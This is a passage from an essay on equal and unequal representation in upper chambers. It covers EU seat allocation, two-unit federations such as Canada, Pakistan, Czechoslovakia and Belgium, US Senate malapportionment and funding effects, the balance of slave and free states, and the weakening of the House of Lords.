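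The objection matters in practice because a majority in the Parliament may not represent a majority of citizens. The 22 smallest states have 34% of the EU's people but 353 of its 720 seats, eight short of a majority. In the Court's view, therefore, a vote in the Parliament cannot by itself give EU laws the democratic authority that national parliaments give to national laws. National parliaments have to supply much of that authority, so the Court insisted on a larger role for Germany's parliament.

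This argument is close to compact theory. Unequal votes are tolerable because the EU rests on an agreement among states that remain sovereign and, unlike American states after *Texas v. White*, can leave. By the same reasoning, the inequality becomes harder to defend as the EU governs more like a single state.

The EU answers that it represents both citizens and states. Under Article 10 of the treaty, citizens are represented directly in the Parliament and states through their governments in the Council. In its 2023 decision, the European Council treated the Parliament's seats as one part of that wider arrangement. Taken alone, this answer seems to support the critics, because if the Council already represents the states, the Parliament could give every citizen an equal vote, as the American House roughly does.

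The Council's voting rule strengthens the answer. Malta has one vote in 27 when the Council counts states but almost no weight when it counts people, so it has less protection there than Delaware has in the Senate. Malta's extra seats in the Parliament partly make up for this. Pukelsheim and Grimmett add that the base seats represent each state's citizens as a body, and the remaining seats represent them as individuals. They also quote a 2007 resolution in which the Parliament called degressive proportionality an expression of solidarity, with large states accepting fewer seats so that small ones can be better represented. These arguments support giving small states some extra weight, but they don't determine how much.

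Muller (2024), in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP*, calls the conflict a "legitimacy dilemma" and proposes addressing its two sides separately. States would get seats in proportion to the square root of their populations, with a minimum of six, which would favour small and middle-sized states even more than the present allocation does. Further seats, filled from EU-wide party lists, would then make each European party's total proportional to its share of all the votes cast. A German and a Maltese vote would count equally towards the strength of the parties, and Malta would keep its six members. But equal influence over parties would satisfy only voters who care mainly about which party wins. Germans would still have fewer members per person than the Maltese, which would matter on issues that divide countries rather than parties, such as how to share out the EU's budget.

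## Equal seats for two unequal peoples: Canada, Pakistan and Czechoslovakia

A government outvoted in the EU's Council can look for different partners before the next vote. Equal representation has a different effect in a union of two members, where there are no other partners to find.

If every unit had one vote and a measure needed more than half of the votes to pass, three of Australia's six states could block it, as could 25 of the 50 American states. In a union of three units, two could block it. In a union of two, one could, because a majority would require both. Equal representation then becomes a mutual veto, in which either of two groups can block a decision. Humans and digital minds would each have such a veto if each controlled one house.

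The veto is this strict only if each side votes as a bloc or the rules count the two sides separately. If members from both units sit in one house and their votes are counted together, a united half needs just one supporter from the other half to win. The Province of Canada and Pakistan counted votes this way, while Czechoslovakia counted its two halves separately for the most important decisions.

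In *Comparing Federal Systems*, the Canadian political scientist Watts (2008) explains why two-unit federations often reach deadlock. In federations with more units, alliances shift between issues, so a unit that loses on one issue may win on another. In a two-unit federation, the same two units face each other every time. The less populous unit keeps insisting on equal influence, and the more populous one comes to resent this.

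| Union | Year | More populous unit | Less populous unit | Larger unit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Province of Canada | 1841 | Canada East, 670,000 | Canada West, 480,000 | 58% |
| Province of Canada | 1861 | Canada West, 1.40 million | Canada East, 1.11 million | 56% |
| Pakistan | 1951 | East, 42 million | West, 34 million | 55% |
| Czechoslovakia | 1991 | Czech Republic, 10.3 million | Slovakia, 5.3 million | 66% |

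When each side has half the seats, the malapportionment index in these cases is between 0.05 and 0.16, far below the American Senate's. Yet none of the three unions has survived in its original form, so the size of the inequality does not reliably predict how much trouble it will cause.

### The Province of Canada, 1841–67

Britain created the Province of Canada in 1841 by joining Upper Canada, which was mostly English-speaking and Protestant, to Lower Canada, which was mostly French-speaking and Catholic. They became known as Canada West and Canada East, and are now parts of Ontario and Quebec. There had been rebellions in both in 1837. The British government sent Lord Durham to investigate, and he wanted a union where English speakers would be the majority and French Canadians would gradually assimilate.

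In his report, Durham recommended representation by population rather than equal seats, and warned that a scheme based on the existing provinces would "perpetuate the idea of disunion" (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2021). He added that if he had misjudged the balance between supporters and opponents of the British connection, a year's immigration would correct it.

The British government chose equality anyway. The *Union Act, 1840 (UK)* gave each section 42 of the 84 seats in the elected assembly. Any bill to change the number of members needed the support of two-thirds of both houses.

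Canada West gained from equal seats at first. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Rep by Pop* says that its Protestants wanted a safeguard against a more populous Catholic neighbour. French Canadians were therefore the first to demand representation by population, and eCampusOntario's *The 1850s* says that English-speaking politicians ignored them. French Canadians numbered about 510,000 of the province's 1,150,000 people, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, so proportional seats would not have given them control of the whole province. But equal seats gave them less weight than their numbers warranted in a union they had not asked for.

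Immigration from the British Isles then reversed the balance. The census of 1851–52 counted 952,004 people in Canada West and 890,261 in Canada East. By 1861 Canada West had 284,525 more people than Canada East. The Province of Canada Legislative Assembly's *Scrapbook Debates, Constitutional Changes* records members quoting that figure in the assembly.

The two sides swapped arguments. George Brown, a Reform politician from Canada West, led the campaign for representation by population, or "rep by pop", and complained of French domination. In 1858 another member proposed redistributing seats by population after the next census, "without regard to any dividing line" between the sections. French Canadians now defended equal representation. Their leader George-Étienne Cartier dismissed the demand in 1861, saying that if Canada West wanted seats for its extra 250,000 people, the codfish of Gaspé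 Bay should have some too. Francis Hincks, a moderate Reformer who sided with the French Canadians, argued that English and French politicians could work together only if they trusted each other, which required equal standing.

Each section had favoured equal seats when it was smaller and seats by population when it was larger. Hincks's argument about trust may have been right, but few people on either side held to it when it went against their interests.

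### Deadlock or imminent defeat

In the usual account, Canada West demanded a change that French Canadians could not accept, no government could last, and politicians ended the deadlock by creating a larger federation. The writer Goldwin Smith later said that Confederation's "real parent was Deadlock". Governments were certainly weak. One ministry, which claimed a majority of two, resigned in March 1864, and its successor fell in June.

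The historian Martin (1993) disputes this account in *Faction and Fiction in Canada's Great Coalition of 1864*. In 1854 the British Parliament had enlarged the assembly to 130 members, 65 from each section, and had repealed the two-thirds rule, so an ordinary majority could now end equal representation. If Canada West's members all agreed, they needed only one vote from Canada East, where at least 16 of the 65 members were not French Canadian. Britain's governor had predicted eight years earlier that English-speakers around Montreal would eventually tip the balance.

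On 14 March 1864 Joseph Perrault, a member from Canada East, proposed keeping equal representation forever and lost by 82 votes to 25. Canada West's members voted 54 to 1 against him, and even Canada East's opposed him by 28 to 24. Martin concludes that French Canadian leaders were facing defeat rather than deadlock. If English-speaking members from Canada East voted with Canada West's, they could impose representation by population with no protection for French institutions. By conceding it first, Cartier could get a separate legislature for Canada East in return.

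Martin's figures show that equal seats were no longer a secure veto, but not that representation by population was about to pass, since a member could refuse to promise permanent equality without wanting to end it at once. The government that fell in June 1864 lost a vote about misused public money, so not every crisis in the union was a quarrel between its two halves. Weak governments seem to have given the leaders an occasion to negotiate, and Cartier had a reason to do so because he faced the prospect of an imposed settlement.

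Brown joined a coalition that month with Cartier and John A. Macdonald, the Conservative leader in Canada West, whom he detested. Macdonald wanted a federation of all Britain's North American colonies. Brown preferred to start with the two Canadas, because he doubted that the others would soon agree. They compromised on a federal system that the other colonies could join, and two did in 1867.

Confederation gave Ontario 82 seats in the new House of Commons, Quebec 65, Nova Scotia 19 and New Brunswick 15. Ontario and Quebec each had 24 members in the appointed Senate, as did the two Maritime provinces together. Brown got representation by population, and Quebec got its own government for local matters. Adding a third region also ended the two-unit structure. Ontario did not have a majority in the Commons, and no region could block a bill in the Senate on its own.

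### Pakistan, 1955–71

When Pakistan became independent in 1947, it had two wings, with about 1,600 kilometres of India between them. East Bengal was a single, mostly Bengali-speaking province with more than half the population. The West had several provinces and princely states, the largest of which was Punjab, and the West supplied most senior civil servants and nearly all army officers. The East could have controlled parliament if seats were allocated by population, and the West could have controlled it if every province had equal seats.

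After years of argument, politicians settled on parity, which gave each wing half the seats. The assembly that wrote the 1956 constitution had 40 members from each wing. In October 1955 the government merged the western provinces and most of the princely states into a single province, West Pakistan, under a scheme called One Unit.

The One Unit merger made Pakistan a federation of two wings instead of several provinces, and the wing became the basic unit of politics. Before the merger, Sindh or the North-West Frontier Province might have sided with East Bengal against Punjab, just as small and large states formed changing alliances in Philadelphia. Many people in the smaller western provinces opposed the merger because they expected Punjab to dominate.

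Pakistan's 1956 constitution gave each wing of the country 150 general seats and five seats for women in a single-house National Assembly. Some Bengali leaders, including Huseyn Shaheed Suhrawardy, accepted fewer seats than their population warranted because they expected parity to extend to government jobs and spending, but it never did.

Voters never elected the assembly either. The president declared martial law in October 1958, and General Ayub Khan took power soon afterwards. Ayub's 1962 constitution kept parity, but 80,000 local councillors, half from each wing, chose the president and the assembly, and the president held most of the power. Pakistan therefore had equal seats for about fourteen years without holding a direct national election for them. East Pakistan's half of the assembly could do little about decisions made by the president and the army.

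Protests drove Ayub from office in March 1969. His successor, General Yahya Khan, abandoned both One Unit and parity before the country's first direct national election. The western provinces regained their separate governments in July 1970, and East Pakistan received 169 of the 313 seats, including seats reserved for women.

The Awami League, led by Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, had promised a loose federation in which the centre would control little beyond defence and foreign affairs. In the December election, it won 160 of the 162 general seats in the East and none in the West. The women's seats brought its total to 167, a majority of the whole assembly. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto's Pakistan People's Party won 81 of the 138 general seats in the West and none in the East.

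Bhutto refused to attend the assembly unless Mujib first agreed to compromise, and on 1 March 1971 Yahya postponed its opening. On 25 March the army began killing Awami League supporters, students and other civilians in Dhaka. The war that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people by most estimates, and millions by some. India joined in December, Pakistan's forces in the East surrendered on the 16th, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh.

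Parity was no longer in force when Pakistan broke up. The immediate cause of the war was the refusal of West Pakistani leaders to let a party from the East govern. They had accepted a half share for the East as long as nobody could use it to take power, and when the East won a majority, they sent in the army. If parity contributed, it did so by postponing that conflict and making each wing a political unit. Watts gives more weight to the East's poor representation in federal institutions generally, an overcentralised government, and the lack of any party with support in both wings.

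### Czechoslovakia, 1969–92

Slovaks had wanted a federation long before the reforms of the Prague Spring put one on the government's agenda in 1968. Soviet-led forces invaded that August and ended most of the reforms, but the plan for a federation survived. The Czechoslovak National Assembly's *Constitutional Act on Czechoslovak Federation* (1968) described the country as a voluntary bond between two equal nations and recognised each nation's right to leave.

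The act created a Federal Assembly with two houses. The Chamber of the People had 200 members, allocated in proportion to population. The Chamber of Nations had 75 members from the Czech Republic and 75 from Slovakia, although there were about twice as many Czechs as Slovaks. Every law needed the approval of both chambers, and for listed subjects the act prohibited "outvoting" by having the Czech and Slovak halves of the Chamber of Nations vote separately.

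| Decision | Approval needed in the Chamber of Nations | Smallest group that could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laws | A majority of members present | 75 members from either republic, or a mixture, if all 150 attended |
| Budget, taxes, currency, prices, wages, foreign trade and the government's programme | A majority of all 75 members from each republic | 38 from one republic |
| Constitutional amendments, the election of a president and declarations of war | Three-fifths of all 75 members from each republic | 31 from one republic |

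Thirty-one members were less than 9% of the 350 in the two chambers, and the list of protected subjects covered most of what a government does. Thirty-eight members from one republic could also remove the government by a vote of no confidence, whereas the Australian Senate cannot remove a government even by refusing supply. If a joint committee could not settle a disagreement between the chambers over a bill within five months, nobody could reintroduce the bill for a year.

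For twenty years this mattered little, because the Communist Party decided policy and members of both chambers approved it. In December 1970 they even voted to return economic powers from the republics to the central government. The Forum of Federations says the federal systems of Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union gave minorities no genuine democratic self-government.

The Communists lost power in November 1989, but the voting rules stayed. After free elections in June 1990, members could use vetoes that their predecessors had held only formally. The country's name had already caused a dispute. According to *Central European Civil-Military relations and NATO expansion*, the assembly dropped "Socialist" from the name in March 1990, then changed it again three weeks later, under Slovak pressure, to the Czech and Slovak Federal Republic.

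At first the Czech and Slovak movements that had led the revolution were allies and held a majority in each chamber, so the two halves could usually agree. But both movements soon split, and no large party competed seriously in both republics. Market reforms also hit Slovakia harder, because it depended more on heavy industry and arms factories. Two years of talks about a new constitution failed.

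In the June 1992 election, Czechs gave the most support to Václav Klaus, who wanted rapid market reform and a federal government strong enough to carry it out. Slovaks preferred Vladimír Mečiar, who wanted slower reform and a much looser union. Neither man could form a federal government or pass a budget without the other's members. In July, Slovak members blocked the re-election of President Václav Havel, who had majority support among the Czechs.

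Klaus and Mečiar agreed to divide the country. Abolishing the federation required a three-fifths majority in each half of the House of Nations, and the act passed narrowly in November 1992. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of that year without a referendum, although polls had not shown a majority for separation in either republic.

### How much parity explains

Czechoslovakia is the best evidence that a mutual veto can cause harm. The rules were nearly the same before and after 1989, but once members of parliament answered to voters and rival parties, a few dozen of them could stop most federal business. Under ordinary majority rule, Klaus might have governed with Czech votes and any Slovak allies he could find. The veto made that impossible, so the two leaders had to agree or split the country.

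The country might still have broken up without the veto. A Czech majority that imposed its economic reforms might have driven the Slovaks to leave sooner, and more angrily. Watts blames the parties, which benefited from hostility to the other republic because none of them needed votes there. His explanation is compatible with the one based on the veto, because the veto turned disagreement into deadlock and the parties had no reason to end the disagreement.

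In the Province of Canada, equal seats encouraged politicians to form governments from both sections, because a party confined to one section could not win a majority. Equal seats also caused the quarrel over representation, which would not have arisen if seats had followed population from the start. But the distrust between English-speaking Protestants and French-speaking Catholics was older than the union and was the reason for choosing equal seats.

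The same problem affects any comparison of two-unit federations. People rarely demand parity from a partner they trust, so unions that adopt it are more likely to break up, whatever their rules. A two-sided conflict can also end a union that lacks parity. Singapore had 15 of the 159 seats in Malaysia's federal parliament, and Malaysia expelled it in 1965 after two years.

### Two-sided unions that survived

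Watts concludes that federations of two or three units are likely to become unstable and fail. He argues that three units are little better than two, because one nearly always comes to believe that the other two have combined against it. He cites Pakistan, Czechoslovakia, Malaysia, and Serbia and Montenegro. Serbia had 92% of the people in the last of these unions, which ended in 2006. These are only a few cases, and Watts chose them because he was studying failure.

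Niessen, Reuchamps and colleagues (2020), in *When Have Dyadic Federations Succeeded and When Have They Failed?*, compared all the democratic federations they could find in which two communities dominated politics, including those that survived. They scored each on conditions such as its electoral system and how far the two groups lived apart, then looked for combinations of conditions that went with survival or break-up.

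Unions tended to survive when the two communities were geographically mixed and had either proportional elections or national parties. Where the communities lived apart, a fairly equal division of wealth and a government that included both communities seemed to matter more. Unions tended to fail when the groups had separate territories, unequal wealth, and neither proportional elections nor national parties. The failures came early, and unions that survived this period usually lasted for many years.

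This is more encouraging than Watts's account, but it is evidence about two-sided politics in general more than about equal seats. Niessen and colleagues include Northern Ireland, Guyana, and Trinidad and Tobago, where two communities share a government but do not form two equal units. Communities that live side by side cannot easily separate, even if they get on badly. The study also leaves out Pakistan as insufficiently democratic, and it covers too few break-ups to show which condition mattered most.

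Tanzania is an untested counterexample. Tanganyika and Zanzibar united in 1964, and changes to the basic terms of the union need two-thirds of the members of parliament from each side. This gives Zanzibar a veto, although the mainland had 32 times as many people in the 2022 census. But two allied parties governed the two sides until they merged, and the merged party has governed both since. As a result, the veto has not been tested with rival parties in control of the two halves, just as Czechoslovakia's had not been before 1989, and it is not known what it would do.

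The Caribbean federation of St Kitts and Nevis has held competitive elections since independence in 1983, but its two islands do not have parity. Nevis, the smaller island, elects three of the eleven elected members of the national assembly. It has its own legislature and a constitutional right to secede if two-thirds of its voters agree. In 1998 about 62% voted to leave, just short of that threshold.

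Belgium is a better test. Dutch-speakers are about 60% of the population, but since 1970 the constitution has required equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers, not counting the prime minister. Laws that change the most sensitive parts of the federal system need a majority in each language group in parliament, as well as two-thirds of all votes. Nearly all the parties represent only one language group. Belgium therefore has the mutual veto, competitive elections and divided parties that Czechoslovakia had in 1992, but it has not broken up.

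Several differences may explain this. The veto covers a narrower range of laws than Czechoslovakia's, so parliament can pass an ordinary budget by a simple majority. Belgium has also transferred subjects such as education to regional and community governments, which leaves fewer decisions for the two groups to make together. Neither side could easily keep Brussels if the country split, because the capital is mostly French-speaking but lies inside Flanders. Watts considers this a major obstacle to separation. Even so, Belgian parties took 541 days to form a government after the 2010 election, while the outgoing ministers stayed on as caretakers.

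## Whether equal seats protect what small units care about

Belgium's two language groups hold their vetoes as groups, whereas small states in America and Australia have equal seats but their senators need not want the same things or vote together. People who say that equal seats protect small units may mean that those units get more public money, can block policies they oppose, or can keep a vital interest safe for generations. The evidence is best for the claim that they get more public money.

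### Federal money per head

Lee and Oppenheimer (1999), in *Sizing Up the Senate*, found that less populous American states consistently receive more federal money relative to their population. Lee's earlier *Representation and public policy* (1998) used 350 observations of states over several years. She found the advantage mostly in programs that spread money across the country under fixed rules that leave officials little discretion.

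Senators help to write those rules, and a senator from a small state has a full vote but can be satisfied with less money. The Monkey Cage's *The (Ever) Powerful Ladies from Maine* (2009) gives an example from that year's economic stimulus. Congress distributed 65% of the extra money for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, by a formula that gave little weight to population, and the other 35% according to unemployment. The Senate had wanted to tie only 20% to unemployment.

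The size of the advantage depends on the kind of spending. Knight (2004), in *Legislative Representation, Bargaining Power, and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, calculated that a state with 10% more senators per resident received only about 0.5% more federal money per head overall. Much of the budget consists of payments such as Social Security pensions, which go to eligible people wherever they live. The advantage was larger for earmarks, which are projects that members of Congress write into spending bills for particular places. Knight compared each state's earmarks in House and Senate bills, so that lasting features of the state, such as its climate or its farms, could not explain the difference. He found that 10% more representation brought roughly 10% more earmark money. Earmarks came to about $23 billion in 2003, roughly 1% of federal spending.

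A larger example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Congress gave state and local governments nearly $1 trillion in four laws, some of which guaranteed every state a minimum amount. Clemens and Veuger (2021), in *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, found that each additional member of Congress per million residents predicted $670 more in aid per head. Differences in lost tax revenue, unemployment or the usual size of state budgets did not explain this. At that rate, Wyoming would have received about $2,500 more per head than California.

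In NBER's *Federal Fiscal Aid to State and Local Governments and COVID-19 Mortality*, Jeffrey Clemens and Anwita Mahajan used the same differences in representation to estimate that every extra $1,000 of federal aid per resident prevented 38 deaths per 100,000 people between 2020 and 2022. If that is right, the formulas probably led to more deaths in large states, which would have received more money if the aid had been divided equally per resident.

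Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa argue in *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money?* that earlier research conflated the effects of small population and slow population growth. Fast-growing states lose federal money per head, so part of the apparent small-state advantage may be a penalty for growth. This is a serious problem for simple comparisons between states, but a much smaller one for Knight's comparison of the two houses, because a state's growth rate is the same whichever house sponsors a project.

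### Counties that lost their extra seats

Every American state has always had two senators, so nobody can observe what happens to a small state's funding when it loses its extra weight in the Senate. Counties provide a better test because their weight in state legislatures changed in the 1960s, when the Supreme Court made those legislatures equalise their districts. *Equal Votes, Equal Money* (Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder, 2000) compares seats per person in about 3,000 counties with the payments per person that each county's local governments received from the state. It uses figures from 1957 and 1962, before the change, and from 1977 and 1982, after it.

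In 47 of the 48 states studied, counties' funding tended to rise or fall with their representation. Ansolabehere and colleagues report that doubling a county's representation raised the payments it received per head by almost 20%, after allowing for changes in poverty, income and turnout, though their coefficient of 0.17 implies about 12.5%. They estimate that equal districts moved about $7 billion a year to counties that had been underrepresented.

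These payments were only about a fifth of state revenue, and the study could not trace where the rest went. The rulings also applied to both houses of a state legislature, while equal Senate seats affect only one house of Congress, so the federal effect may be smaller.

The results also suggest that small counties had not needed extra seats to get a fair share. Before the change, the average county, which was small and overrepresented, received 25% more per head than its state's average. Afterwards, when large counties had their full voting strength, it still received 6% more. The extra seats had given small counties an advantage, but there is little sign that they had prevented exploitation.

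### Votes by state and votes by party

Small states can use the Senate to block a policy as a group only if their senators agree about it, and on national questions they usually don't. This weakens the usual case for the Senate's veto, which a letter writer quoted in Dorf on Law's *The End of the Two-Senators-per-State Rule* (2018) makes by saying that without it the largest states could "completely ignore the rest of the nation". In May 2022, for example, a bill to protect access to abortion failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51, although its supporters represented more people, and the twenty senators from the ten smallest states split ten to ten.

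Evans (2024), in *Senate Countermajoritarianism*, credited each senator with half of the state's population and found that the winning side represented fewer people than the losing side in about 12% of recorded Senate votes from 1789 to 2022. The rate rose from 2% in 2013–14, when Democrats controlled the Senate, to nearly 40% in 2017–18, when Republicans did, though state populations had hardly changed. Over the whole period, close votes and the share of the population that the majority party represented helped to explain changes in the rate, but changes in how unevenly people were spread among the states did not.

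Since 1945 only 3% of votes on passing whole measures have gone this way, so Evans thinks equal seats matter mainly because they stop proposals before that stage. The Senate's rule requiring more than a simple majority to end debate sometimes offsets the effect of equal seats. Since 1917, a majority has voted to end debate but fallen short 570 times. In 153 of those votes, the senators who blocked the majority represented more people than the majority did. In the other 417, the rule added to the advantage of senators who represented fewer people.

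Australian senators also vote by party. The Parliament of Australia's *The Pursuit of State Interests in the Senate* quotes one senator who had "never ever seen a vote in this place based along state lines". A long-serving senator told the political scientist Scott Brenton that senators owe their first allegiance to the party that gets them elected. Some still take up their state's concerns. South Australians mentioned the Murray–Darling river system, which reaches their state only after three others have drawn water from it.

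The Parliament of Australia's *Papers on Parliament No. 52* includes the reply that equal seats influence parties before any vote in the Senate. On this account, no party can safely neglect any state, because Sydney and Melbourne cannot supply a majority in both houses, whereas Canadian governments relied largely on Toronto and Montreal and alienated the outlying provinces. This effect is plausible, and voting records could not show it. But an Australian government needs a majority only in the House, where New South Wales and Victoria have more than half the seats. A party that neglected the small states could still take office, though it would have more difficulty passing laws.

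### Policies and racial groups that lose

If senators vote by party, equal seats help whichever party is stronger in small states. For much of the twentieth century this made little difference, because both American parties had urban liberal and rural conservative wings, as New America's *The Senate has always favored smaller states* explains. According to Evans, equal seats have benefited Republicans most since the late 1960s, and by a wide margin since the mid-1990s.

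Johnson and Miller (2023), in *The Conservative Policy Bias of US Senate Malapportionment*, estimated which Senate decisions equal state representation has changed. They took 804 votes between 1961 and 2019 that the magazine *Congressional Quarterly* had rated as important, and reweighted the senators' votes as if each state had one seat and the other fifty seats went to states by population. This reversed 138 results, or 17%. Votes on gun control and abortion shifted most, with an average gain of about seven votes for the Democratic position. In one reversed result, the Senate would have overridden President George H. W. Bush's veto of the Civil Rights Act of 1990, a bill that would have made it easier for workers to prove discrimination.

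Equal seats helped pass measures as well as block them. Of the 138 reversed votes, 76 were on proposals that passed but would have failed under the new weights. Most bills still needed the House's approval, but the Senate alone confirms judges and senior officials. Appointments made up a disproportionate share of the reversals under President Trump. In 1787, Madison had feared that the Senate would use its separate powers this way.

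These figures don't predict what a different Senate would have done, because parties would have chosen other candidates and proposed other bills if seats had been allocated differently. Important votes also tend to be closer than ordinary ones, so they are easier to reverse. But Johnson and Miller's weights still favour small states, so a fully proportional Senate might have differed more.

The same rule reduces the representation of some racial minorities. Johnson and Miller report that 75% of Latinos and 64% of Black Americans live in the twelve most populous states. About 60% of all Americans live there, so on this measure Latinos lose a good deal and Black Americans only a little. In *Racial Representation and U.S. Senate Apportionment*, Malhotra and Raso (2007) calculated how many seats each group lost through equal representation and found both substantially underrepresented. They expected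 the gap to keep growing only for Latinos. Senators can win a vote without support from any state that has a large Black or Latino population.

### The balance of slave and free states

Madison had also told the Convention that slavery divided the states more deeply than size did. The longest deliberate use of equal seats to protect a vital interest supports his claim. Between 1820 and 1850, equal seats gave half the Senate to the slave states, which ranged in size from Virginia to Delaware.

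In 1819 the House of Representatives voted to phase out slavery in Missouri as a condition of statehood, and the Senate refused. The Missouri Compromise of 1820 admitted Missouri with slavery and Maine without it, and banned slavery from most of the remaining western territory. Congress then kept the numbers of slave and free states roughly even.

| Free state admitted | Slave state admitted | States on each side afterwards |
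|---|---|---|
| Maine, 1820 | Missouri, 1821 | 12 and 12 |
| Michigan, 1837 | Arkansas, 1836 | 13 and 13 |
| Iowa, 1846, and Wisconsin, 1848 | Florida and Texas, 1845 | 15 and 15 |
| California, 1850 | None | 16 free, 15 slave |

By 1850 the slave states had only about two-fifths of the population, even counting enslaved people. The House had voted in 1846 and 1847 to ban slavery from any land taken from Mexico, but the Senate never passed the ban.

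The political scientist Barry Weingast (2002), in *American Civil War Project*, argues that this balance made possible a credible commitment, a promise that others can trust because the side making it could not break it or would have no reason to. The Constitution already protected slavery through provisions such as the three-fifths ratio and the clause on returning people who escaped. Weingast thinks none of these would have stopped a determined antislavery majority, but that holding half the Senate could. Northern politicians therefore had little to gain from attacking slavery, and most left it alone.

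The commitment lasted only as long as Congress could find new slave states. According to Weingast, it could not keep finding them because the cotton boom raised the price of enslaved people until slavery was no longer profitable in the West, and because immigration made the North grow faster than the South. Democratic leaders tried to bring in Kansas as a slave state in the 1850s and failed. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, promising to leave slavery alone where it existed but to stop its expansion. Even if he kept that promise, he could not bind the next president. Eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded, and the war that followed killed roughly 700,000 people and ended slavery.

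The main criticism of Weingast's account is that alliances between northern and southern politicians protected slavery more than equal numbers did. When the Senate rejected the plan to restrict slavery in Missouri in 1819, free states had 22 of its 42 members, so some northerners must have helped defeat it. In 1854, four years after the slave states had lost their equal share, Congress opened Kansas and Nebraska to slavery. The pairing of free and slave states also did not follow a strict rule, because Congress could not control where people settled. For most of 1846, for example, slave states outnumbered free states by two.

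Weingast's argument is compatible with much of this evidence. Southern leaders could lose their northern allies at the next election, and having equal numbers of slave and free states protected them against that risk. By 1860 many of those allies had lost their seats and the balance between the states had ended, which helps to explain why Lincoln's victory alarmed slaveholders so much. But the votes of 1819 and 1854 make it unlikely that the balance alone kept slavery safe.

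### Judging a veto by its use

Equal Senate seats helped the slave states protect a vital interest, slavery, for decades. The number of enslaved people grew from 1.5 million in 1820 to 3.2 million in 1850. None of them had a vote, and the veto that protected slaveholders from the national majority helped keep them enslaved, so we cannot conclude that a veto does good just because it works.

Constitution-makers cannot foresee every use of a veto, but they can ask who is already under the protected group's power and whether those people have any say over the veto. In 1820 everyone in Congress knew that enslaved people were under slaveholders' power and had no say. Limiting the veto to a list of vital subjects, as Belgium does, would not have helped, because slaveholders would have put slavery first on the list.

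Peace is not a sufficient test either. Weingast concludes that successful constitutions reassure groups powerful enough to overturn them. That may well be how constitutions last, but it directs protection to groups that can threaten the union, which slaveholders could do and the people they enslaved could not.

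## How protected upper chambers lose power

In 1850 the slave states kept all their Senate seats but no longer held half the chamber, because Congress admitted California without a slave state to match it. A guarantee of seats protects only part of a group's influence, which also depends on the chamber's powers, who chooses its members and how many members other units send. Article V of the US Constitution gives special protection only to the equality of the states' votes in the Senate. Governments have weakened Britain's House of Lords, Germany's Bundesrat and several other chambers that do not give units equal seats, and the same methods could weaken chambers that do.

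### Britain and the threat of new peers

Until 1911 the House of Lords could reject any bill from the elected House of Commons. Most of its members had inherited their seats, and the Conservatives had a permanent majority. In November 1909 the Lords rejected the Liberal government's budget, which raised taxes on land and high incomes. With support from Irish nationalists and the Labour Party, the Liberals stayed in office after two elections in 1910 and introduced a bill to end the veto.

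The Lords had to pass that bill too. But the monarch could create new peers on the prime minister's advice, and no law limited their number. In August 1911 Lord Morley announced that if the Lords defeated the bill, the King would create enough peers to outvote any combination of opponents (The Spectator, 1911). According to PoliticsHome, the Liberal leader in the Lords spoke of 300 to 400 new members, and there were plans to introduce them at six an hour.

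In Hansard (1911), the Conservative Lord Midleton called the bill odious but argued against defeating it. If the Lords resisted, he said, the government would gain a majority in both houses by creating new peers and could give Ireland home rule within a year. If they gave way, they could still delay a bill for two years, which would give them time to turn the public against it. Lord Salisbury had suggested that the Conservatives could create peers of their own when they returned to office. Midleton replied that nobody would trust them if they copied a practice they had just called an outrage. The bill passed by 131 votes to 114, with 37 Conservatives and thirteen bishops in the majority.

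Under the Parliament Act 1911, a bill that deals only with taxes, spending or public borrowing can become law without the Lords' consent one month after it reaches them. The Speaker of the Commons decides which bills qualify, and no court can review the decision. Other public bills could become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passed them in three successive sessions over at least two years. The Lords kept a full veto over any bill to extend a parliament's life beyond five years.

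Midleton was right that delay could matter. The Commons first passed the Irish home rule bill in January 1913, but it did not become law until September 1914, after the First World War had begun. Parliament suspended it the same day, and it never took effect.

The *Parliament Act 1949* later cut the Lords' two-year delay to one year and two sessions. UK Parliament notes that the government used the 1911 procedure to pass the 1949 Act without the Lords' consent. The Institute for Government counts seven bills that have become law this way, including the 1949 Act, and adds that the threat of using the procedure can persuade the Lords to back down.

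In 1911, Conservative peers gave up powers to save their seats. Pack, in *The concessions behind the 1911 Parliament Act*, points out that they kept their permanent majority and the hereditary chamber. The Act's preamble promised a new chamber "constituted on a popular instead of hereditary basis" but gave no date, and most hereditary peers kept their seats until 1999. The seats lasted much longer than the powers would have if the King had created 400 Liberal peers.

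### Who chooses American senators

The American Senate kept its powers and an equal number of seats for each state, but in 1913 state legislatures lost the right to choose its members. Roger Sherman had wanted equal votes mainly to protect state governments, so this change removed much of his reason for equal votes.

By the 1890s, the state legislatures that elected U.S. senators often could not agree on one, and some candidates bribed their way into the Senate. Delaware, whose delegates had fought hard for equal votes, had no senators from 1901 to 1903 because its legislature was deadlocked. The House of Representatives voted several times for direct election, but the Senate would not agree.

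The states then changed the system. In Oregon, candidates for the legislature could promise to elect whichever Senate candidate won a popular vote, and in 1909 a Republican legislature kept that promise by electing a Democrat. By 1912 as many as 29 states gave voters some part in choosing senators, and many legislatures had asked for a convention to propose an amendment for direct election. Senators who already owed their seats to voters had little reason to oppose it. Congress proposed the Seventeenth Amendment in May 1912, and three-quarters of the states had ratified it by April 1913.

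The Seventeenth Amendment moved the election of US senators from state legislatures to voters. Each state kept two senators with one vote each, so the change did not need every state's consent. Utah's legislature rejected the amendment and had to comply anyway.

How much the legislatures lost is debatable. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1955 that they had never controlled senators effectively, because they could not recall a senator who ignored their instructions. The legislatures had also asked for the change. But they gave up the power to refuse a senator another term, and whatever influence came with it. A governor who objects to a federal law now has to lobby senators like anyone else.

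### Fewer laws for the Bundesrat to veto

German state governments have more direct influence, because their own ministers sit in the upper chamber, the Bundesrat. Each state has between three and six votes, depending on its population, and must cast them all the same way. The Bundesrat can veto some laws but only object to others, and the Bundestag, the elected lower house, can override an objection. Between 2002 and 2005 the Bundesrat objected to 22 laws, and the Bundestag overrode it every time (Bundestag, 2026).

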